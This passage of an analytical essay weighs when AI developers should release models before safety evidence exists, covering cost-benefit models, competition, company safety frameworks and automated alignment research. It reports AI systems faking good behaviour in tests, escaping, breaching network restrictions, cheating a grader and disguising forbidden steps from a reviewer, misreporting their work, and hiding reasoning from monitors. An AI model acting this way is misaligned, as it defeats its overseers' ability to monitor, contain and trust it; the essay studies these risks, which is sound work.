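The essay is mainly about an AI system, or a small group of people controlling one, seizing power. In its scenario, a company uses a model internally to automate AI research and build a more capable successor. The successor takes over after the company releases it, but the earlier model has already shaped its goals during internal use. Even before release, the successor may be able to fake good behaviour in tests, escape, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it.

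Meanwhile, the delay leaves governments and the public knowing less about what AI can do, gives a few people sole use of the strongest models, and leaves outside safety researchers to study weaker ones. The essay's main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had been using internally since 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

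The author also gives arguments against this view. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and defending against biological attacks is likely to be harder than defending against cyberattacks. Public release also lets competitors use a model in their own AI research, which speeds up the field. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

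The Hugging Face breach supports the first half of the argument, because the harm came from models that the public had never been able to use. It supports the second half much less, because releasing those models would have added the risk of misuse without making OpenAI's test environment more secure. If the main danger is internal, the direct remedy is to restrict internal use until the evidence is good enough, as METR recommends.

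The case for early release also depends on which benefit matters most. The essay is probably right that giving a model to a few selected organisations raises public awareness much less than releasing it to everyone. But a limited outside release could supply much of the missing safety evidence, because independent researchers could study the strongest model and publish their findings while the developer could still monitor its use and withdraw it.

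The essay's strongest point is about delays that restrict only the public. If a company holds a model back for safety while using it to build the next one, it reduces the risk of public misuse but still relies on the model in the work where a hidden fault could do the most lasting damage. To justify that, the company needs evidence about its own use of the model before that use begins.

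## Can promised benefits or competition justify releasing before the evidence is in?

A company that lacks safety evidence about a model can still argue that waiting for it would do too much harm, because people would go without the benefits for longer or a less careful rival would release something similar first. Either argument could justify a release in the right circumstances. But the best-known claims about the benefits of AI were not about release decisions.

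### What the benefit claims were about

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would let people make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in "5-10 years" (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). The prediction is about AI in general, and the five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists, so it doesn't help a company decide whether to release its current model this month or next. At the start of the essay, Amodei also calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a good future, which gives little support for rushing past them.

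Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that humanity "is close to building digital superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay predicts enormous gains from faster science and higher productivity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease within a decade or so. Both were talking about AI in general. Neither was arguing for faster development, and neither named a model that people needed sooner.

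Critics sometimes read more into such statements. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says Altman's central thesis seems to be that AI is "all upside". But in his essay Altman also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and calls on developers to solve the alignment problem, and in 2023 he repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Amodei of arguing for accelerationism, the view that AI should advance faster. He bases this on Amodei's later essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and quotes its last line, "We have no time to lose". That line could just as well be about dealing with those risks. Häggström is more convincing when he says that Amodei treats continued progress as the only way forward. But wanting progress to continue is different from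 wanting it to speed up, and Amodei has since postponed Anthropic's next big training run.

### From a better future to a release date

To turn a prediction about AI into a case for releasing a model now, a company has to show four things:

- The benefit is real.
- This release brings it nearer.
- People lose the benefit, or a significant part of it, if the company waits.
- The expected harm from releasing without the evidence is smaller than that loss.

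If Amodei is right, the benefit is real, but a particular release may not contribute to it. A model that writes better office software, for example, may do nothing for biology. The company could answer that its revenue pays for research that will lead to more useful models, but the same revenue also speeds up the development of more dangerous ones.

The company also has to be careful about how it counts the losses from a delay. If it waits four weeks, users lose what the new model would have let them do in those weeks beyond what the old one could, not a century of medical progress. For people who die in the meantime, though, the loss is permanent. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to nearly 4.8 million in four weeks. If a particular release determined when medicine could prevent most deaths, a four-week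 delay would be a disaster.

No release so far comes close to that. Bostrom himself thinks that even systems just short of artificial general intelligence are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A company that wants to count lives saved by an earlier release therefore needs to say which patients the release would help and how.

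### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay depending on whose lives he counts. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* counts everyone who might ever live. Each year of delay reduces the number of future lives, but extinction would prevent all of them, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

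His 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, better medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. With x as the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

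(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Nearly all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If success raised the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of failure. People live longest on average if they launch when the risk has fallen to

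P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and P is about 19%. The best wait is then about eight months if the starting risk is 20%, and a little over nine years if it is 50%.

The recommendation to launch with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone depends on ignoring future generations and valuing a year of life equally whether it is someone's 50th or their 1,000th. When Bostrom gives less weight to distant years, or to years added to an already long life, the best delay before launch usually gets longer, though seldom by decades.

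Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as favouring a rush to superintelligence, and says that its restriction to existing people gives Bostrom a way to deny responsibility for that conclusion. Bostrom does write that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In an online discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. They would have some basis for doing so, because Bostrom offers the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to anyone who wants a practical conclusion.

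The second half of that slogan applies to releases that lack safety evidence. In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety work goes fastest just after a system is finished, because researchers can then study the real system. For many of the risks he considers, the best plan is to pause at that point for a few months to a few years before full deployment. He also models a series of imperfect safety tests and finds that people do best when they launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. These results depend on his assumptions about how fast safety improves. A company that cites Bostrom in favour of speed would still have to explain why it wants to skip the stage when he thinks waiting is most useful.

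### Jones on growth and extinction

Most of the benefits that companies can promise from a new model are economic, and it takes a great deal of economic growth to justify even a small risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, explains why. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but has a yearly probability δ of ending humanity. People should go on using it until

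v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States today v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000.

As people get richer, v rises, because another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. The key assumption is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. At 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit that no amount of wealth can exceed.

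The table shows how long people should use the AI if it raises consumption by 10% a year.

| Risk aversion | Best length of use at a 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Best length of use at a 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | None |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already less than 6, so people should stop at once. Jones says he made up the two risk figures. He uses them to show that a difference between 1% and 2%, which nobody can measure, can change the answer from 40 years to none.

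Jones finds one major exception, which is when AI also helps people live longer. The benefit is then in the same units as the risk, so people can rationally accept much more risk. Bostrom's high limits on acceptable risk also come from counting longer lives as a benefit. A company that defends a risky release by pointing to economic growth therefore has a weaker case than one that can show the release will save lives.

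The results also depend on the details of the calculation. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to ask how long people should pause AI. The post was corrected in August 2025 because its code for calculating the best pause had contained an error. In the corrected results, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Keeping the choice open

Bostrom and Jones both consider decisions about AI as a whole. An older idea from environmental economics is more useful for a single release. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a piece of wilderness now, which cannot be undone, and waiting, which may reveal how much the wilderness is worth. They showed that this chance to learn has a value of its own, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

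Suppose a model has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 50. Releasing it now is better than never releasing it, because the average result is a gain of 9 − 5 = 4. Now suppose the company could first run a perfectly accurate safety test, and the delay would reduce the result by 1. It would then release the model only if it passed, for an average gain of 9 − 1 = 8, twice as much as from releasing now.

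Suppose the company can withdraw a faulty model so quickly that the loss is only 5. Releasing at once is then worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, which is more than waiting is worth. So the case for waiting is strongest when a company publishes a model's weights, and weaker when it can switch the model off.

The case for waiting depends mainly on the company learning something useful in the meantime. If a fault would appear only in use, a small, closely monitored release can provide that information while leaving the company mostly free to decide later whether to release more widely.

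Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to technologies that could transform the economy. They assume that some of the damage would be irreversible and that society learns about the risks over time. Under those assumptions, as Jones summarises their result, delaying adoption can be best. In their model, people adopt the technology gradually, speeding up as they become more confident that it is safe. This favours starting with settings where a failure would do little lasting harm, but it doesn't establish how long a company should test a particular AI model.

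### How large does the risk have to be?

A simple inequality can do that, at least roughly. Waiting for a test pays when

p × s × L > B × d

Here p is the chance that the model causes a serious harm, s is the share of such harms that the test would prevent, L is the loss if the harm happens, B is the model's yearly benefit, and d is the delay in years. The left side is the loss the company can expect to avoid by testing, and the right side is the benefit it postpones.

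Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is worth $1 billion a year to society, a safety test takes four weeks, the harm would cost $50 billion, and the test would prevent half of such harms. The delay costs $1 billion × 4/52, or about $77 million. If p is the probability of the harm without the test, the test's expected saving is p × 0.5 × $50 billion. The two amounts are equal when p is about 0.31%, or 1 in 325, so the company should wait if the risk is any higher.

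The next table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time. It uses $10 million as the value of a life, as Jones does for the United States.

| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.31% |
| The test also wrongly holds back 10% of safe models for another six months | 0.51% |
| The test prevents only 5% of harms | 3.1% |
| The model is worth $20 billion a year | 6.2% |
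| The model also saves 1,000 lives a year | 3.4% |
| The model saves 1,000 lives a year, but the harm would kill a million people | 0.017% |

False alarms raise the break-even risk because they delay safe models without preventing any harm. In this example, they add an average of about $50 million to the cost of testing. They would matter far more if the test failed half of all safe models, and a company with such a test should probably improve it first.

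Including lives in the calculation can raise or lower the break-even risk. If the model saves 1,000 lives a year, a four-week delay leads to about 77 deaths, and the company can justify releasing at ten times the original risk. But if the harm is an epidemic that kills a million people, the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 5,900. A calculation that includes the patients a model might save but omits the people it might kill will nearly always favour release.

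The value of s depends on the company as well as the test. If managers intend to release the model whatever the result, the test prevents nothing, so s is zero and waiting is never worthwhile. Bostrom makes the same point about safety tests in general.

B is also easy to exaggerate. It should include only what the new model provides beyond what people can already get from existing models. A company's revenue is a poor measure of this, because a customer who switches from a rival brings in money without making society much richer.

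Nobody knows p for a new model, so the inequality can't settle an argument by itself, but it can show where two people disagree. In the original example, someone who thinks p is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 5% will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about every benefit.

### "Others will do it anyway"

A company might accept all of this and reply that its own restraint would make no difference. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, people will face the danger whatever the company does.

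If a rival will offer an equally good model in a few weeks, users will get most of the benefits whatever the company does, so B × d shrinks and the argument from benefits is weaker. A company can't easily claim both that the world urgently needs its model and that somebody else is about to release the same thing. It can resolve the contradiction by arguing that its version is safer, but that requires safety evidence it doesn't yet have.

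The reply is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose five companies offer models that could help someone make the same weapon. Each can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, because if it withdrew, the attacker would use one of the other four. But if all five withdrew, the attacker would have no model to use, so the companies can create a large risk together even though each one's claim is accurate.

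The risk of loss of control grows with each company whose model might escape and attack other organisations. Having a rival did not make OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face any less harmful.

The industry's history also suggests that companies help create the competition they cite. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have had good reasons for thinking it would be more careful than the others, but the result was four companies in the race instead of one.

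Häggström compares the argument that "someone else will do it" to always choosing betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The comparison is a little unfair to a company that would stop if its rivals did, because a player who always betrays would carry on. Häggström acknowledges that his account of the leaders' motives is speculative.

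Bostrom's long list of ways a pause could backfire gives companies little support for releasing before the evidence is in, because it mostly describes the dangers of government bans. Development could move underground, shift to the military or continue in less cooperative countries. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead, if anyone is ahead at all. But a company with a three-month lead could run a four-week test and still be first.

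### What the companies' rules say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competition in their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

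The requirement to confirm the facts is valuable because it rules out relaxing a safeguard on the basis of a rumour. The requirement to be safer than the rival is much weaker, since almost any safeguards would meet it if the rival had almost none. The limit on how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards therefore depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for fear that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", a situation that it says has not yet arisen. Its policy of July 2026 makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

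- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over its automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
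- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in.

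The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to rely on the argument from marginal risk without saying so. Anthropic defines this argument as the claim that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If the industry as a whole poses a high level of risk and Anthropic relies partly on this claim to go ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also set out any benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the claim plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

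These requirements are useful because they put the argument in writing and bring in people besides the chief executive. But the word "unavoidably" is questionable, since some of the danger from other systems comes from their developers trying to keep up with Anthropic.

### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

A company does not bear most of the harm it might cause. In the original example, with a loss of $50 billion, if the company gains the whole $1 billion a year but would have to pay only $5 billion of the damage, it breaks even at a risk of about 3.1%, ten times society's break-even risk. At a risk of 1%, the company would profit from releasing immediately, while everyone else would be better off if it waited.

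Even a developer who would die in an AI catastrophe may accept too much risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. They may benefit only if AI arrives in their lifetime, whereas humanity can wait.

Häggström's main objection is about consent. He imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Shortly before the release of GPT-5, Häggström wrote that Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

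The comparison exaggerates what anyone knew about GPT-5. Häggström gives no estimate of the risk from that model, though he puts the current risk from AI development in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small. His question still applies to any release that could kill people who never chose to use the product.

He accepts that informed consent in the medical sense won't work here, because no large project would ever go ahead if every person could veto it. He asks instead for democratic consent, and suggests in his reply to Bostrom that agreement from a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable minimum before anyone builds superintelligence.

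Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. In Bostrom's model, the old, the sick and the poor generally do better with an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones likewise finds that people with low consumption would rationally accept more risk in exchange for growth. A well-off majority that voted to wait could harm a dying minority. But neither model shows that the poor would receive the benefits. Jones assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth, and Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would gain.

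Developers don't need the whole world's consent for every chatbot upgrade. If a fault can harm only people who use the model and know about the fault, their choice to use it is a reasonable form of consent. But customers can't accept catastrophic risks on behalf of everyone else, and those risks accumulate with each release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. If companies instead accepted an independent 2% risk for each release, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

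Somebody therefore has to set a limit on the combined risk from all releases. No single company can do that, and under current California and European Union law, each developer decides what risk is acceptable for its own models.

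## Have companies delivered safety research by the dates they promised?

A developer that sets its own limit on risk can also count on future research to keep it within that limit. Developers who argue this way concede that today's methods won't secure much stronger systems, but say better ones will exist by the time anyone needs them. The nuclear industry similarly opened power stations before it had a permanent place for the waste.

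For this to work, safety research has to stay ahead of capability throughout, and someone has to be able to verify that it has. Safety researchers could meet every target they set themselves and still fall behind. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the best model is at 8 and existing safety methods work for models up to 10. If capability grows by 50% a year and the reach of the safety methods by 20%, both will be at 12 after one year, and after that the methods will no longer work for the best model.

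When safety research is late, a developer can protect people by delaying release until it is done. OpenAI accepts this in principle, writing in *AI progress and recommendations* that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this needs more technical work. The danger comes when a company's capability work stays on schedule while its safety work falls behind.

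### OpenAI's four-year goal

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Its existing techniques relied on people supervising AI, and people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI believed such systems could arrive within the decade.

OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. To train it, OpenAI would use other AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The company would then search the system's behaviour and internal workings for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

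OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that. The team instead got compute through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of the people said the company had never explained whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year.

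The two readings differ greatly. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and its supply doubled annually, to 800 units in the fourth. At 5 units a year, the alignment work would get 5% of the supply in the first year and 0.6% in the fourth. At 20 units a year, its share would fall from 20% to 2.5%. The share would shrink on either reading as OpenAI's supply grew, because the company had tied the pledge to the computing power it already had.

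Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI could still argue that the pledge covered all its work on the problem, not just that team's, since it had said it expected many teams to contribute. But nobody outside the company can check whether it has kept the pledge in that sense without figures for what all those teams have used.

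The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet missed the research goal. It had called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and warned that it might not succeed, so missing it would be a failed forecast. But OpenAI had promised the computing power, and it had the means to provide it.

Success also looks unlikely. OpenAI said in a footnote to the 2023 announcement that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so. But its current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the alignment deadline.

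Progress has been uneven. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra's intended successor, the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at telling users honestly what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's promises are smaller and easier to check. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists goals with target dates, and the company reports when it meets or changes one. On 2 April 2026 it reported that it had met two goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a third in October.

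| Goal | Date | Status | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security research projects | Reported 2 April 2026 | Met: two projects chosen and started | Anthropic |
| Write an internal report on how better data retention could improve safeguards | Finished 29 March 2026 | Met; in May Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal | Anthropic |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Open on 5 May; Amodei published principles for legislation in November | Anthropic |
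| Carry the moonshot projects forward | 15 and 30 September 2026 | One date moved from 15 May; some progress published | Anthropic |
| Check training data and models systematically against Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Open on 5 May; the August risk report draws on an alignment assessment | Anthropic |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October 2026 | Anthropic, by comparison with its own bug bounties |
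| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due | Anthropic |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due | Anthropic |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due | Anthropic |

The two goals met by April were modest, since starting a project or writing a report doesn't make a model safer. The October result is better evidence because Anthropic had said what it would compare and by when, had expressed only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and finished almost three months early.

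Anthropic ran both the new system and the comparison. It used bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, although the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. Anthropic also wanted the system to help it stay ahead of state-backed attackers, but outperforming bounty hunters doesn't show that the system can do that.

In May, ten days before the deadline for one moonshot project, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months to concentrate on its broader list of security improvements. It also openly acknowledged that one safety method may not be ready when people need it. Early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

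Anthropic dropped the follow-up on data retention because it thought other internal processes would put enough pressure on its staff. Outsiders can't see those processes. Anthropic's employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust get an unredacted version of the Roadmap, so people other than the managers responsible can notice a missed goal. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which lists solving "the technical problems of AI safety" among five aims, also includes the Trust's comments on the company's progress, though the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

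The evidence is partial for the goals whose dates have passed since May. If the principles that Amodei published in November were the promised policy proposals, they came more than four months late. Anthropic's August risk report covers part of the work on Claude's constitution, but that work also includes regular checks of the training data. One moonshot project concerns provable inference, roughly a way to prove that an output came from the claimed model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page links to a progress report on this project, but "progress" could mean anything from a first experiment to a working system.

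Even if Anthropic meets every date, it may have models that require better security months before that security is in place. The company finds it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expects to have met most of the goals by then, but its broadest security goal isn't due until July.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy, including the Roadmap, "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is accurate because Anthropic can change any goal, though it says it will try not to weaken one merely because it missed it. Publishing the dates is still worthwhile, since outsiders would not otherwise know that the moonshot work had fallen behind schedule.

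### Having AI do the safety research

OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on AI to do much of the research, and there is now some evidence on whether AI can do it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic, whose models the study used.

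For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and proposed a training method in writing before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests, and the agents could see each other's results. They were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

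The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the gap closed on each test. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one test and 25% on another scores √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40%, and a method scores zero if it fails to improve the result on even one test. This discourages agents from doing well on one test at the expense of the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

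On all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't affect how well they did.

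Companies would eventually need a model to help align a stronger successor, and Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but the audit covered only ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

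A monitor also caught the agents attempting to cheat 39 times among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Some agents built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. However, the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and these agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

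### Who checks the automated research?

All these results depend on having a test for each fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the most important safety questions have no such test. It concludes that even if the AIs doing the research aren't secretly sabotaging it, the plan could still lead people to trust a dangerous system.

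Under one plan, people use one generation of AI agents to study the next and estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimated probability is low enough, the new agents do the same work on the generation after that. To make the estimate, someone has to judge what laboratory tests imply about behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. People often get such questions wrong and can't look up the answers. An agent trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.

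Someone also has to combine the evidence. Suppose five studies each find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share mistakes, because the copies have the same weights and training.

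Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research can't depend on later experiments to expose earlier errors, as most sciences do, because people might discover an error only after deploying a misaligned system. They see two possible remedies, but neither is ready. One is to train agents on questions that people can check and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break hard questions into parts that people can judge.

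The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because research on them is safer to automate, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also note that agents can't measure their progress on a new fault that has no test. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Automated research is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress on known faults, but a company can't yet use it to show that its safety methods will be ready for its next few models.

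### Safety cases before training

By September 2026 OpenAI openly doubted both halves of the promise. Pachocki warned that progress in alignment might not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence. He also reported that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out before answering, was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix that reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and this supervision may teach them to hide things. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

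Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and wants widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before they continue.

On 28 September OpenAI proposed such a standard for its own training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by being rewarded for results. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

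Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. These rules are useful, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines also don't apply to internal or public deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

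OpenAI had already shown that it would sometimes wait for evidence. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September after a model in training got around its network restrictions.

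There has been some follow-through since. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. These measures go further than the September guidelines. Outsiders can't judge the quality of the safety cases without reading them.

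OpenAI also concedes in the November post that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During research it relies heavily on containment: frontier training has no live internet access, and teams of its strongest models try to break out. In 2023 OpenAI hoped to solve alignment before it needed the solution. It now trains very capable models without that solution and tries to contain them, so its safety evidence has to show that the containment works.

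Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a set capability level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first level, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

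OpenAI wants to base the levels largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. But Pachocki acknowledges that different labs' figures are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them with internal code. Until the labs share a measure, no outsider can reliably tell when a company has reached a level at which it must provide the proof. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and that body could start by agreeing on a shared measure.

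## How are forecasts of AI progress used, and how accurate have they been?

A company that promises to have safety methods ready in time relies on a forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive. People also cite forecasts in arguments about testing, and those who agree on a date often draw opposite conclusions from it.

### One forecast, opposite conclusions

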